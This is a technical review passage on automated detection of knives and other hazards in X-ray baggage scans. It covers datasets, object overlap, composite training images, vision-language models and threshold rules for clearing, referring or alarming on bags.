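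A hat does not obscure a knife in an X-ray image. If a model finds a knife alone but misses it next to a hat, the cause is more likely to be the model's output step, training labels or thresholds than the image. If the knife is under a laptop, the model may miss it because the laptop obscures it in the image.

### A second view or a CT scan

A second view from another direction can separate objects that overlap in the first. A laptop lying flat covers most of a bag when seen from above but appears as only a narrow band from the side, so a knife under it may be visible below the band. However, different objects overlap in the side view, and the knife may be edge-on and look like a thin dark line. The system should therefore clear a bag only if no hazard score reaches its threshold in either view.

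*Can a Second-View Image Be a Language?* (2025) notes that human operators routinely compare top and side views, but most public collections of scans have only one view. *Dual-view X-ray Detection* (2024) introduced a large collection of paired views to help fill this gap. Many models that use both views merge them as extra image data, without matching the objects in one view to those in the other.

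Computed tomography (CT) combines measurements from many directions into a three-dimensional image, so a knife under a laptop occupies a separate position from the laptop. Screeners can rotate the image, and passengers can leave laptops in their bags. CT scanners cost considerably more than ordinary ones, and metal in the bag can cause streaks and other distortions in the image.

Early attempts to detect weapons automatically in CT images gave promising results on small datasets. Wang, Bhowmik and Breckon (2020), in *On the Evaluation of Prohibited Item Classification and Detection*, adapted Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet to three dimensions and reached an average precision of about 88 out of 100 for handguns and 76 for bottles. They had only 267 scanned bags for handguns and 305 for bottles, and they counted a box as correct at an IoU of just 0.1. The figures are also out of date, since certified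 software is now reaching airports.

### The main collections of baggage scans

Public collections differ greatly in what a classifier can learn from them or be tested on. The table's figures come from the papers that introduced the collections and from comparisons by Cani and colleagues and Gao and colleagues. "Items" are the objects that each collection's makers chose to label as prohibited.

| Collection | Classes | Images | Harmless bags | Several items and overlap |
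|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIXray (2019) | 6 | 1,059,231 | 99% | Ordinary clutter, not graded |
| OPIXray (2020) | 5, mainly knives | 8,885 | None | Test images in three grades of overlap |
| HiXray (2021) | 8, no guns or knives | 45,364 | None | 2.3 items per image |
| PIDray (2021) | 12 | 47,677 | None | Test images with one item, several items or hidden items |
| CLCXray (2022) | 12, blades and drink containers | 9,565 | None | At least two items in nearly 60% of images |
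| EDS (2022) | 10 | 14,219 | None | 2.2 items per image, three scanners |
| PIXray (2022) | 15 | 5,046 | None | 3.0 items per image |
| XSeg (2026) | 30 | 98,644 | None | Partial to severe overlap |

The column for harmless bags matters most to a buyer, because a test in which every image contains a hazard cannot measure the false alarm rate. *SIXray* (2019), whose images come from subway stations, is the only dataset in the table that includes harmless bags. One of its subsets combines 1,000 hazard images with all 1,050,302 harmless ones, which is closer to the mix at a real checkpoint, though hazards there may be much rarer still.

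Images labeled harmless also need checking. Cani and colleagues report that a later team searched SIXray's supposedly harmless images and found 2,578 that contained a prohibited item. More than a fifth of the images now known to contain one had therefore been labeled harmless. A model trained on the original labels learned to ignore those items, and a test using the same labels would have counted correct alarms as false.

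The extended version of PIDray described in *PIDray* (2022) has 124,486 images. Gao and colleagues count 47,677 with a prohibited item, so about 62% should be harmless. To create the hazard images, the PIDray researchers placed prepared items at random in the bags of people passing through security. They had only 2 to 15 examples of each kind of item, so the same knife may well appear in many images. If it appears in both the training and test images, a model can score well by recognising that particular knife.

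The terms a dataset uses for its contents can also mislead. *Towards Real-world X-ray Security Inspection* (2021) introduced HiXray, a dataset of images from daily work at an international airport. The airport's own inspectors drew the bounding boxes, which makes the labels unusually trustworthy. But the "prohibited items" include laptops, mobile phones and water, so a high score on HiXray is no evidence that a detector finds weapons.

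None of the six collections that Cani and colleagues tested has a class for hats or other clothing, so the labels cannot be used to find images of a knife beside a hat. PIXray-A, an addition to PIXray, is one partial remedy. According to *Improving X-Ray Baggage Instance Segmentation with Shared Point-Based Mask Refinement* (2026), it marks the region of the object that overlaps each prohibited item.

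### What detectors do with overlapping items

The previous section gave results for two of the ten detectors that Cani and colleagues compared, and the other eight follow much the same pattern. Average precision fell by 1.2 to 4.9 points from the lowest to the highest grade of overlap in OPIXray. In PIDray, nine of the ten detectors scored within about one point of their single-item result when images held several items, and the tenth scored 4.6 points lower. Deliberate hiding lowered all ten scores far more, by 10.9 to 20 points.

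The PIDray result concerns images with several prohibited items, so it does not show the effect of adding one harmless object to the same bag. OPIXray's grades of overlap may also be milder than the overlap possible in a passenger's bag. Gao and colleagues argue that most collections before theirs contain too few images with several overlapping items.

A change of scanner appears to lower detectors' scores more than moderate overlap does. EDS contains images from three machines, and Cani and colleagues trained each detector on one machine and tested it on another. YOLOv8 averaged 54.7, and Co-DETR, the best of the ten detectors, averaged 65.3. Both scored above 73 on the other five collections. The comparison is rough, because EDS has different items and there is no result for training and testing on the same EDS machine. Still, a supplier's results from one type of scanner are weak evidence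 of how a detector will perform on another. Cani and colleagues found no clear link between the number of images in a collection and the detectors' scores on it, so a large test set does not make up for using images from a different machine.

*CRaFT-XDet* (November 2026), a paper on a new detector, still describes reliable detection under severe clutter, overlap and differences between scanners as an open problem.

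### Inserting hazards into harmless bags

Real scans of hazards are slow to collect. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Taming Generative Synthetic Data for X-ray Prohibited Item Detection* that each image takes up to a minute, not counting labelling. Many developers therefore use software to insert hazards into scans of harmless bags, as airports do to test screeners. The software records where it places each hazard, so nobody has to draw a box around it.

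Bhowmik, Wang and Gaus (2019), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, tested how well detectors trained on composite scans work on real ones. They rotated each of 123 isolated guns, gun parts and knives at random and blended it into one of 3,366 harmless scans at a random place inside the bag. They trained detectors on real images, composites or an equal mixture, and tested all of them on real images. The best detector's average precision for knives was 85 after training on real images, 66 on composites and 74 on the mixture. For firearms it was 91, 86 and 87.

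The mixture replaced half of the real images with composites and kept the total the same, so the experiment doesn't show whether composites help when a developer adds them to all the available real images. Bhowmik and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the small number of different objects in the composites. The blending may also have contributed.

They calculated each new pixel as 90% of the hazard's brightness plus 10% of the bag's. With the numbers from the table above, the knife over the laptop gets a brightness of 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 10%, or 19%. The correct value is 2%. The laptop alone has a brightness of 10%, so the inserted knife makes the image lighter, which no real object can do. A model may learn to look for these light patches, which will not be there when somebody packs a real knife under a laptop.

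Wen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *OneFocus*, make the same objection to Mixup, a common method that blends two whole pictures. Their alternative follows the Beer–Lambert law:

1. Take the logarithm of each image's brightness, as a share of the full beam, to recover the attenuation at every point.
2. Add the attenuation of the hazard to that of the bag.
3. Convert the sum back into brightness.

For the knife and the laptop, this gives 20% × 10%, or 2%. The program also accepts a position only if the hazard lies entirely inside the bag. Existing collections had too few images with heavy overlap, so Wen and colleagues produced 3,000. To make them, they collected clean images of 28 kinds of item and harmless backgrounds of varying density, from metal baskets to plastic bags.

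The method's accuracy depends on the brightness values it is given. The law applies to the measured intensity of the beam, but most public collections contain images that the scanner has already coloured. Gao and colleagues warn that this colouring distorts the measurements non-linearly. Developers who can get the raw measurements from the manufacturer should use those.

Sun and colleagues instead used an image generator to add the hazard to a real scan. At first the hazards were too clear, with nothing in front of them, so the researchers blended part of another object from the same bag into each one. The hazards also rarely filled the boxes assigned to them, so a second program corrected the boxes. Average precision was 1.2% higher than with earlier methods of making synthetic images. The gain is modest, and the method does not ensure that the generated images are physically accurate. Such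 images may be useful for training, but the final test should use real scans.

### Building a test set around matched pairs

A buyer who wants to know whether a hat can hide a knife from a particular system has to arrange the test. The core is a set of four scans of the same bag, with everything else in the same position:

| Contents | Correct result | Meaning of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Packed bag | Clear | Ordinary clutter causes a false alarm |
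| Packed bag and hat | Clear | The hat causes a false alarm |
| Packed bag and knife | Flag | The system cannot find this knife in this bag |
| Packed bag, knife and hat | Flag | If it flagged the knife alone, the hat has cost it the detection |

The last two scans form the matched pair, because comparing knives in some bags with knives and hats in others would mix up the effect of the hat with differences between the bags. The first two scans show whether the system reacts to the knife itself. They also ensure that hats appear equally often with and without a knife, so a model cannot do well by treating a hat as a sign of safety.

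The same four scans can then be repeated with other companions for the knife, because each kind tests something different:

- A hat is easy to see through and looks nothing like a knife, so a miss points to the model or its thresholds.
- A laptop is dense and tests the limits of the image.
- A comb or a metal ruler resembles a knife, and the detector may merge the two boxes.
- A gun is a second hazard and tests whether the system marks both.

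For each companion, the tester should scan the two objects apart, partly overlapping and fully overlapping. For X-ray images, it helps to record how much of the beam the companion lets through, because an object such as a hat can cover the knife completely and still let most of the beam through. For camera images, the visible share of the knife is the better measure. Further groups should vary the number of objects, for example by placing one hazard with one, five or ten harmless companions. Some bags should contain two or three hazards.

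Takele, Velayudhan and colleagues (2026) offer a useful model for a knife test in *A Benchmark Dataset for Concealed Improvised Explosive Device Detection*, although they studied a different hazard. They graded concealment in five steps from fully visible to highly concealed, varied position and orientation, and included harmless versions of the same devices. They also kept all images of one physical device and its hiding place together, in either the training set or the test set. A knife test should do the same, using knives that the supplier has never had.

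They left out devices so completely hidden that detection was not feasible. That is reasonable for comparing detectors, but a screening test should include them, because a checkpoint cannot exclude such bags and would clear them. The buyer should keep these images in a separate group and report the misses.

The labels should come from a packing list written before the scan, because people who label the finished image can overlook the same knife as the model. The mislabelled images in SIXray show this.

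The results should stay in pairs too. Suppose the system sees 200 pairs and flags both scans in 170 of them, only the scan of the knife alone in 18, only the scan of the knife with the hat in 4, and neither in 8. The detection rate is 94% for the knife alone and 87% with the hat. The 18 pairs should be examined first, starting with the knife's score in each scan. If the score barely changed but fell below the threshold, a lower threshold may be enough. If it dropped sharply, the model needs different training images or a different output step. The 4 pairs with the opposite result indicate how much the scores vary for no obvious reason, and the number of pairs a test needs depends partly on that variation.

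Composite images can add many more pairs with little effort, because a program can insert the same knife into the same bag with and without a hat. They are good for finding weaknesses, but the tester should confirm both weaknesses and reassuring results with real objects on the scanner that the site will use.

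## Using vision-language models to judge a whole scene

A detector can report only the classes on its list, whereas a vision-language model can answer written questions about an image. The model's image encoder turns the picture into numbers, a small connecting network converts these into a form a language model can process, and the language model writes the answer piece by piece.

A vision-language model can list everything in a picture, so it can report both a hat and a knife instead of choosing one. An operator can ask it about axes even if nobody trained it to detect them. It can also answer questions about how objects relate, such as whether a knife is on a chopping board or in somebody's hand. But an answer such as "no knife" comes without a score, so the operator has no threshold to lower unless they also ask for a probability.

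### Models built for baggage scans

General models have learned mostly from photographs, which look very different from X-ray images. *STING-BEE* (Velayudhan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) shows how three models, all now old, responded to scans of two bags, one with a blade and one with a 3D-printed gun. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro described both bags without mentioning the threat, and the third model mistook the scans for medical images.

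The researchers then spent about 3,100 hours packing, scanning and labelling bags to train their own model, also called STING-BEE. Their collection, STCray, has 46,642 scans, each with a written description of what it contains and what covers the threat. Only 949 of the scans are harmless, which is a small sample for measuring false alarms.

STING-BEE can name the threats in a scan, mark them with boxes, describe the bag and answer questions. It answered 53% of four-option multiple-choice questions correctly. It was better at identifying which threat was present (80%) than at counting threats (45%).

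It was much worse at locating threats in scans from other collections. At an IoU of at least 0.5, it located 12.5% of threats in scans with one threat and 4.8% in scans with several. The change of scanner explains part of the drop, since Faster R-CNN, trained on the same STCray scans, located only 1.5% in a similar test.

Velayudhan and colleagues argue that missing one of several threats matters less in practice, because any detected threat is enough to flag the bag. In one of their own examples, however, the model marks a battery and misses an explosive. The bag would be flagged, but a screener who finds the battery could then overlook the explosive, an error known as a subsequent search miss.

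Wen and colleagues trained their model, OneFocus, on 52,124 scans with descriptions, including the composites described in the previous section. They compared it with STING-BEE and with Qwen2.5-VL, the general model on which they built it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to multiple-choice questions:

| Question | Qwen2.5-VL | STING-BEE | OneFocus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the item? | 63.2 | 66.7 | 76.5 |
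| How many are there? | 45.2 | 30.1 | 60.7 |
| Which item is it? | 33.1 | 56.1 | 75.2 |
| Questions with a misleading option | 54.8 | 50.0 | 69.7 |
| Average of all six types | 56.9 | 47.8 | 72.8 |

The general model did better overall than STING-BEE, so a model made for baggage is not necessarily better. OneFocus was best throughout but still miscounted in about four cases out of ten. Wen and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice tests may overestimate a model's reasoning. At a checkpoint, the model would have no list of possible answers to choose from.

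OneFocus also had trouble marking items, especially when several looked alike. Its average precision was 32.2 on its own collection and 18.5 on PIDray, where YOLOv8 scored at least 79.7 in the tests by Cani and colleagues. The comparison is rough and favours YOLOv8, which was trained on PIDray, but the gap is too wide for OneFocus to replace a detector. Neither study tested the leading general models of late 2026 on baggage, and those may do considerably better.

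### Items that are dangerous only in combination

Some threats consist of parts that look harmless on their own. In *Falcon*, Michael, Alansari and colleagues (2026) studied explosive devices taken apart and spread through a bag. They scanned about 7,000 bags with three kinds of inert parts, then digitally removed parts to produce about 50,000 images with different combinations.

The Falcon model first outlines the objects in the scan. It then scores whether each kind of part is present, whether each pair could work together and how risky the whole bag is, and passes these scores to the language model along with the image.

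After training on these scans, Falcon and two other models correctly identified whether a given part was present about 98% of the time. Before training, STING-BEE scored 57%. Always answering "yes" would give the same score, because each of the three kinds of part appears in four of the seven possible combinations.

The three trained models did far worse on questions about which set of parts could belong together. Each scored about 15%, while always naming the same one of the seven combinations would score about 14%. This is hard to reconcile with Falcon's 95% accuracy in naming the part missing from an incomplete device, so the way the test posed or scored the question may partly explain the low scores.

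Falcon was much better than the other models at marking all the parts that could form a device. Its overlap with the correct regions was 50 out of 100, against 20 for the next best model. Finding the parts was a bigger obstacle for Falcon than combining them. Its score rose to 79 when Michael and colleagues gave it perfect outlines of the parts, but only to 60 when they told it which of its own outlines belonged together.

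The researchers defined in advance the three kinds of part and the rules for combining them, so Falcon's results are not evidence that a model can recognise a dangerous combination nobody has described to it.

### Errors towards alarm

*WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten general models could tell that a robot's next movement would cause harm. The models included GPT-6-Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. In 21 of the 300 questions, a simulated robot was cutting a vegetable beside a person. The robot made the same cut each time, but the person's hand was on the board in seven scenes and away from it in the other 14.

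Eight models flagged all seven dangerous scenes. Seven of these eight also flagged at least 12 of the 14 safe ones, and five flagged every scene. Only Gemini 4 Argon largely distinguished dangerous scenes from safe ones, with two false alarms. Twenty-one questions are too few for precise error rates, but most of the models clearly reacted to the knife and took little account of the hand.

That response would be right at a school entrance, but in the school's kitchen it would raise an alarm whenever somebody prepared lunch. An operator who wants the model to judge how a person is using a knife needs to test it on pairs of scenes like these, in which only the position of the hand changes.

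Unusual scenes also cause false alarms. In *Hazard or Anomaly?*, Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues (2026) generated 610 images and labelled each one separately for hazards, which could cause immediate harm, and anomalies, which are only out of place. They tested six models, most of them now dated, such as GPT-4.1. Without worked examples in the prompt, the models found 89% to 95% of the hazards, but only 60% to 77% of their alarms were correct. In one case, a model mistook ketchup on a person for blood.

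Rewording the prompt changed the balance between missed hazards and false alarms, much as moving a threshold would. When prompted to work through the question in steps, GPT-4.1 found 97% of the hazards, and 71% of its alarms were correct. When given four worked examples instead, it found 90%, and 80% of its alarms were correct. Half of the test images contained a hazard, so these figures imply false alarm rates of about 40% and 23%, both far too high for a checkpoint.

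Improvements from better prompts may not carry over to other images either. On an earlier collection of 200 photographs, the prompt with examples did poorly. A simpler prompt that asked about hazards and anomalies separately was more accurate than the original safe-or-dangerous question. Operators should treat the prompt as part of the system and repeat the tests whenever they change it.

### Errors towards clearance

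General models also miss hazards that are small or away from the centre of the picture. For *Fine-Grained RLAIF for Visual Safety*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated 1,200 images with such hazards and paired each with a harmless-sounding question. An answer counted as correct only if it named the hazard and explained the danger. GPT-o3, a leading model of 2025, did so for 69% of the chemical hazards but only 30% of the images in the violence category.

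The researchers then split the task into two steps, first extracting the hazards from the image and then answering the question. GPT-o3's scores rose to 89% and 75%. Much of the original failure therefore came from not telling the model to look for hazards. A screening prompt should ask directly about knives and other hazards, because a model asked only to describe the picture may describe a hat accurately and leave out the knife.

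Xu and colleagues also trained a smaller model to zoom in on suspicious parts of an image before answering. Its accuracy rose from 18–57%, depending on the category, to 87–93%. Giving it the zoom tool without this training helped much less. Every test image was supposed to contain a hazard, so the study gives no false alarm rate. A model trained to search for small hazards may also report some that aren't there.

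The same model can both raise false alarms and miss hazards. In tests by Shan and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 flagged all 21 knife scenes but detected only 35 of the 100 hazards in the full set. The hazards it missed included collisions and falling objects.

### Matching properties to objects

A model may recognise the right objects and properties but assign the properties to the wrong objects, which researchers call a binding failure. Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, looked for a cause in CLIP, an image encoder that STING-BEE also uses. They gave CLIP the text "a green square" and a picture of a red square and a green circle. A map of the image regions that influenced the match highlighted both shapes, although neither was a green square.

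The researchers then recorded the activity of 24,576 of CLIP's artificial neurons on 500 pictures of simple coloured shapes. Some neurons responded to several properties, for example both circles and squares. The more neurons two properties shared, the closer together they were in CLIP's output and the more often CLIP confused them.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues call this relationship weak, and the evidence for it comes from toy pictures and a single encoder. It is only a possible explanation of binding failures. In screening, a binding failure should not by itself cause a model to miss a knife, but it could matter when the decision depends on which of two people is holding the knife. The models' trouble with the knife and the hand looks similar, but nobody has tested whether it has the same cause.

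### Training a model to abstain

Some images don't show enough to decide, even for a model that makes none of these errors. *HumblePRM* trains models to recognise such images by splitting their answers into three parts. The model first describes the image, then judges whether the description supports a firm conclusion, and then responds.

During training, a second, smaller model scores each part separately. It learned from 3,000 example answers, half of which contained a deliberate error. Some of these misdescribed the image but reasoned correctly from the false description, while others described it accurately but drew an overconfident conclusion. The scoring model can therefore penalise unjustified confidence even when the final answer is right.

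For comparison, the researchers trained another scoring model on the same examples but let it judge only the final response. They used each of the two to train Qwen 3.5 2B, a small vision-language model:

| Training | Correct on clear images | Correct on ambiguous images |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.4% | 48.7% |
| Only the final response scored | 54.7% | 48.3% |
| Each part scored | 54.1% | 61.6% |

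On the ambiguous images, an answer was correct only if the model declined because the image was unclear. A confident refusal counted as an error. Scoring only the final response did not improve the result on these images, while scoring each part raised it by 13 percentage points. With a larger model, Gemma 4 E4B, the gain was smaller, from 59.0% to 63.6%.

A second grading scheme measured whether the models now abstained too often. The version of Qwen trained on each part abstained on 91.1% of the ambiguous images and 4.8% of the clear, safe ones. The version trained on final responses was worse on both counts, at 72.5% and 11.7%. At a checkpoint, abstaining on 4.8% of harmless bags would send about one in 21 to a person.

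The two grading schemes give 61.6% and 91.1% for the same model on the same images, so the exact figures are not very reliable. GPT-5.4 graded all the answers and helped select the ambiguous images, and no person checked its judgments. Each result also comes from a single training run. The advantage of scoring each part is more credible because it appeared in both models and under both schemes.

The tests did not include baggage scans or weapon detection on security cameras. The method also would not help if the model described a clear picture of a knife beside a hat without mentioning the knife.

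### Sole judge, second reader or assistant

The comparison by Shan and colleagues is evidence against using a general model as the sole judge. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of safe cases passed. A small model they trained for the task reached 94%, while the best of the ten general models reached 73%. Averaging the probabilities from all ten gave only 69%, so combining them did not help. Extra inputs, including the safety rules and worked examples, raised GPT-6-Astra to 81%.

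The gap almost closed on tasks that were new to the specialised model. In 200 such cases, GPT-6-Astra with the extra inputs detected 43 of 57 hazards, compared with 36 for the specialised model, but it also flagged 27% of the safe cases, compared with the specialised model's 9%.

These strengths and weaknesses suit a vision-language model to the role of second reader. A detector can search for the hazards on its list, while the vision-language model looks for others, such as axes. The second reader should be able to flag an image that the detector has passed, but not to cancel the detector's alarm. With the extra inputs, the general models typically took 21 to 48 seconds per answer, so they could read only some of the bags without stopping the belt. A smaller model may be fast enough to read them all, but the operator would have to test its accuracy separately.

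A reviewer could also use the model as an assistant, for example by asking whether there is a second knife under the laptop. The counting results make this risky, because a wrong "no" could end the search too early. None of these studies measured whether reviewers find more hazards with such help. The evidence for using the model as a second reader is stronger but still indirect, since it comes from simulated robots. An operator should first run the model alongside the existing system without letting it affect decisions.

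## Setting the rule for clearing, alarming or referring an image

Whichever model scores an image, the system needs a rule for using the scores to clear the image, refer it to a person, or raise an alarm that sends the bag straight to a hand search. Most published rules refer an image when the model's confidence in its answer is low, so they don't refer an image of a knife beside a hat if the model labels it "hat" with high confidence.

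### Chow's rule and selective classification

The standard rule for when to decline to answer comes from a 1970 paper by Chow. *RISAN* (Kalra, Shah and Manwani, 2021) gives its form for two classes. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer, and d for declining, where d is between 0 and 0.5. If the model's preferred class has probability p, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p, so declining has the lower penalty when p is below 1 − d.

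With d = 0.2, the system refers every image on which its top confidence is below 0.8. A cut-off of 0.8 therefore implies that a wrong answer is five times as bad as a referral, even if nobody chose that ratio deliberately. It also implies that all wrong answers are equally bad, so mistaking a knife for a hat is no worse than mistaking a scarf for one.

A selective classifier is a model that may decline to answer. *Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks* (Hasan, Abdar and colleagues, 2023) defines coverage as the share of images the model decides and selective risk as its error rate on those images. If a model decides 900 of 1,000 images and gets 18 of them wrong, its coverage is 90% and its selective risk is 2%. Declining more images usually lowers both.

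*Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (Kashani Motlagh, Davis and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three ways to choose the cut-off. Developers can set a penalty for declining to decide, as Chow did. They can also set a minimum accuracy and decide as many images as possible, or set a minimum coverage and make those decisions as accurate as possible. With only two classes, a fixed cut-off of 0.5 never makes the classifier decline an image, because the higher of two softmax scores can't be below 0.5.

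Their own method needs no preset penalty or minimum. It sets a separate cut-off for each class so that, allowing for chance, the model would have classified no more than about half of the declined images correctly. On an artificial dataset with four overlapping classes, this raised accuracy on the examples the model classified from 71.4% to 83%.

These criteria do not suit screening. Selective risk counts misses and false alarms together, so in the earlier example of a million bags with 100 hazards, a system that cleared every bag would miss all 100 hazards and still have a selective risk of 0.01% at 100% coverage. Requiring that half of the declined answers be wrong would stop the system from referring thousands of harmless bags to catch one knife, even where that is worth the effort.

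### A rule based on the cost of a miss

A screening rule can start from the costs instead. Suppose an image contains a hazard with probability p. A review costs r, which includes the average cost of any search the reviewer then orders. A miss costs C, and the reviewer catches a share h of the hazards. The expected costs are:

clear: p × C

refer: r + p × (1 − h) × C

Referring is cheaper when r is less than p × h × C, which gives the rule:

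refer if p > r / (h × C)

With r = 1, C = 10,000 and h = 0.8, the threshold is 1/8,000, or 0.000125. At that probability, 8,000 images contain one hazard on average. Reviewing them all costs 8,000, and an 80% chance of preventing a loss of 10,000 is also worth 8,000.

These numbers are invented, and C is the hardest to set because someone has to assign a cost to a missed knife. C also strongly affects which bags are referred. In the example of a million bags, the prevalence is 0.0001, just below the threshold. If C were 20,000, the threshold would halve to 0.0000625, and the rule would refer any bag that the model could not distinguish from the average. The model would then save work only by showing that some bags are safer than average.

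If reviewers caught only 40% of hazards (h = 0.4), the threshold would double to 0.00025, and the system would refer fewer images because each review would be less likely to catch a hazard. The operator should then improve the review or search more bags by hand, since clearing more images would lower the calculated cost but let more knives through.

The same reasoning gives a second threshold, above which the bag should skip the review and go straight to a hand search. If a hand search costs s and finds a share g of the hazards, it is the cheaper choice when:

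p > (s − r) / ((g − h) × C)

With s = 20 and g = 0.95, this threshold is 19/1,500, or about 0.013. The system would then clear images below 0.000125, refer those between 0.000125 and 0.013, and raise an alarm for the rest. A European airport that uses APIDS software has no use for the second threshold, because a screener has to resolve every alarm anyway.

In all these formulas, p is the probability that the image contains any hazard. If a model checks for 20 hazards that rarely occur together and gives each a probability of 0.00001, none reaches the threshold alone, but their total of 0.0002 does. At such low thresholds, a system that compares each class's probability with the threshold separately can clear images it should refer.

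### The knife and the hat under each rule

*A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2022) describes a rule for self-driving cars that lies between Chow's rule and the cost rule. The car's software lists the most probable classes until their probabilities add up to a chosen level, such as 95%. The car then acts in a way that is safe for every class on this list, called a credible set. In the paper's example, a person walking a bicycle scores 0.55 as a cyclist, 0.40 as a pedestrian and 0.05 as a car, so the car must behave safely towards both a cyclist and a pedestrian.

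Salay and Czarnecki note that there may be no action that is safe for every class in the credible set. This is rarely a problem in screening, because the system can always refer the image. It should refer any image whose credible set contains a hazard.

The table compares the rules on two pictures, assuming for now that the scores are true probabilities. In the first, the hat has a raw score of 5 and the knife 3, as before. In the second, the knife still has 3, but the hat is more recognisable and has 13.

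| Rule for referring | Hat 5, knife 3 | Hat 13, knife 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax score below 0.8 | Clear (hat 0.88) | Clear (hat 0.99995) |
| Hazard in the 95% credible set | Refer | Clear |
| Knife's softmax score above 0.000125 | Refer (0.12) | Clear (0.00005) |
| Knife's sigmoid score above 0.000125 | Refer (0.95) | Refer (0.95) |

Chow's rule clears both pictures, the second with nearly complete confidence. The cost rule refers the first because the knife's probability, 0.12, is 960 times the threshold. With softmax, however, even the cost rule clears the picture once the hat's raw score is about 9 points higher than the knife's. Only the multi-label model, which gives the knife a separate sigmoid score, leads to a referral both times. A better rule therefore can't fully make up for an output in which a higher score for the hat lowers the knife's probability.

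The credible set fails on the second picture because, at a level of 95%, it can leave out a hazard with a probability of almost 5%, which is 400 times the cost rule's threshold. The level would have to be 99.9875% to match the cost rule.

### Probabilities that have to be right near zero

The cost rule works only if the model is well calibrated at very low probabilities. For example, about one in 10,000 images with a score of 0.0001 should contain a hazard. Testers can't confirm this by showing that nine in ten answers are right at a score of 0.9. They would need about 80,000 images with a true hazard probability of 0.000125 to find even ten hazards.

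Prevalence causes a further problem, because developers often calibrate a model on a collection with far more hazards than a checkpoint sees. Suppose half of the images in the collection contained a knife, against one in 10,000 at the checkpoint. If the images are otherwise alike, a score can be converted through its odds, which are p / (1 − p):

odds at the checkpoint = odds from the score × (hazard odds at the checkpoint / hazard odds in the collection)

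The softmax score of 0.12 has odds of 0.136. Multiplying by 0.0001 gives a probability of about 0.000014, a ninth of the threshold, so the cost rule would clear the first picture after all. The sigmoid score of 0.95 has odds of about 19, and the same multiplication gives a probability of about 0.002, which is 16 times the threshold. The knife is equally visible in both cases, but the hat lowered the softmax score so much that the corrected probability fell below the threshold.

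On the scale of such a model, the threshold of 0.000125 corresponds to a score of 0.56. An operator who entered 0.000125 without converting it would probably refer far too many bags. A supplier should therefore state the share of hazards in the images used for calibration.

Temperature scaling, a common way to improve calibration, divides the raw scores by a number that developers fit on images kept out of training. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues fit a separate number for each class. Dividing by 2 would reduce the hat's lead in the second picture from 10 to 5 and raise the knife's softmax score to 0.0067. Scaling can correct exaggerated confidence, but a picture of a hat alone with the same raw scores would get the same knife score, so scaling can't be used to distinguish the two pictures.

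### Setting the threshold from known hazards

Conformal risk control sidesteps the need for accurate probabilities. It uses a set of images with known contents, called the calibration set, to find a threshold that keeps the average error below a target. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the least cautious setting that satisfies:

n / (n + 1) × R + B / (n + 1) ≤ α

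Here n is the number of calibration images, R is the average loss on them, B is the largest possible loss for one image, and α is the target. To control misses, the operator uses only images that contain a hazard and counts a loss of 1 for each one the system clears. B is then 1, and the condition becomes:

(number of misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next image as a miss, as a precaution. With 999 calibration images and a target of 2%, the number of misses plus one may be at most 20, so the system may miss at most 19. The operator sets the threshold at the twentieth-lowest of the 999 hazard scores, and the system then refers or flags every image whose score reaches it.

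The images must not come from the training set. A target of 2% requires at least 49 hazard images with no misses, and a target of 0.1% requires at least 999.

The method meets its target when the new images resemble the calibration images. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried it on COCO photographs, using 4,000 for calibration and 1,000 for testing. They set it to miss at most 10% of the classes in an image on average, and over 1,000 random splits of the data it missed 9.96%.

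That experiment counted every class equally, but in screening the loss should count only hazards. With equal counting, a model that reported the hat and missed the knife would have the same loss as one that reported the knife and missed the hat, because each missed half of the classes in the image. A model could even meet a 10% target while missing every knife, provided that knives were rare.

A 2% target is also met only on average across possible calibration sets. With 999 images, about one set in 20 would by chance produce a threshold with a true miss rate of roughly 2.8% or more. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026), which describes controlling the miss rate of a camera-based alarm, mentions a stricter method by Tong and colleagues that keeps the error below the target with high probability. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 2%, an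 operator could allow only 12 misses among the 999 images.

### Guarantees that leave out the missed object

A supplier's "conformal guarantee" may have little to do with misses. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that some methods for detectors guarantee only that the box around a detected object is large enough. Such a guarantee doesn't cover objects the detector never found. A conformal guarantee usually covers misses only if the developers calibrate the score threshold itself.

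*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) does this by setting the score threshold first, then the boxes and classes. *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024) applies the method to small growths in the lungs and controls the share that the detector misses in each scan. Both are closer to what a checkpoint needs, although a system that finds the gun but misses the knife in the same bag counts as half right.

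A guarantee on the miss rate does not limit false alarms. A useless model could reach a 2% miss rate by flagging 98% of all bags at random. The operator therefore has to measure the false alarm rate on harmless bags at the chosen threshold. If it is too high, the operator needs a better model or has to accept a higher miss rate.

Some suppliers may prefer to guarantee the error rate among cleared bags. This rate is harder to control because it can rise when the system becomes more cautious. If one of ten cleared bags contains a hazard, the error rate is 10%. Referring one of the harmless bags raises it to about 11%, although the system misses no more hazards than before. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their ordinary method can fail badly for error rates that behave this way.

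Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gives a separate guarantee for such cases. It allows an additional error that depends on how far the threshold moves when one calibration image is left out:

additional error = 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × K / (n + 1)

K is the expected largest move, in places on the sorted list of scores. With a 2% target, 999 images and a K of 2, the guaranteed error rate rises to about 2.4%. This guarantee is mathematically sound but nearly useless at a checkpoint, because if only one bag in 10,000 contains a hazard, a system that cleared every bag would easily meet it.

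### Changed bags, new hazards and concealment

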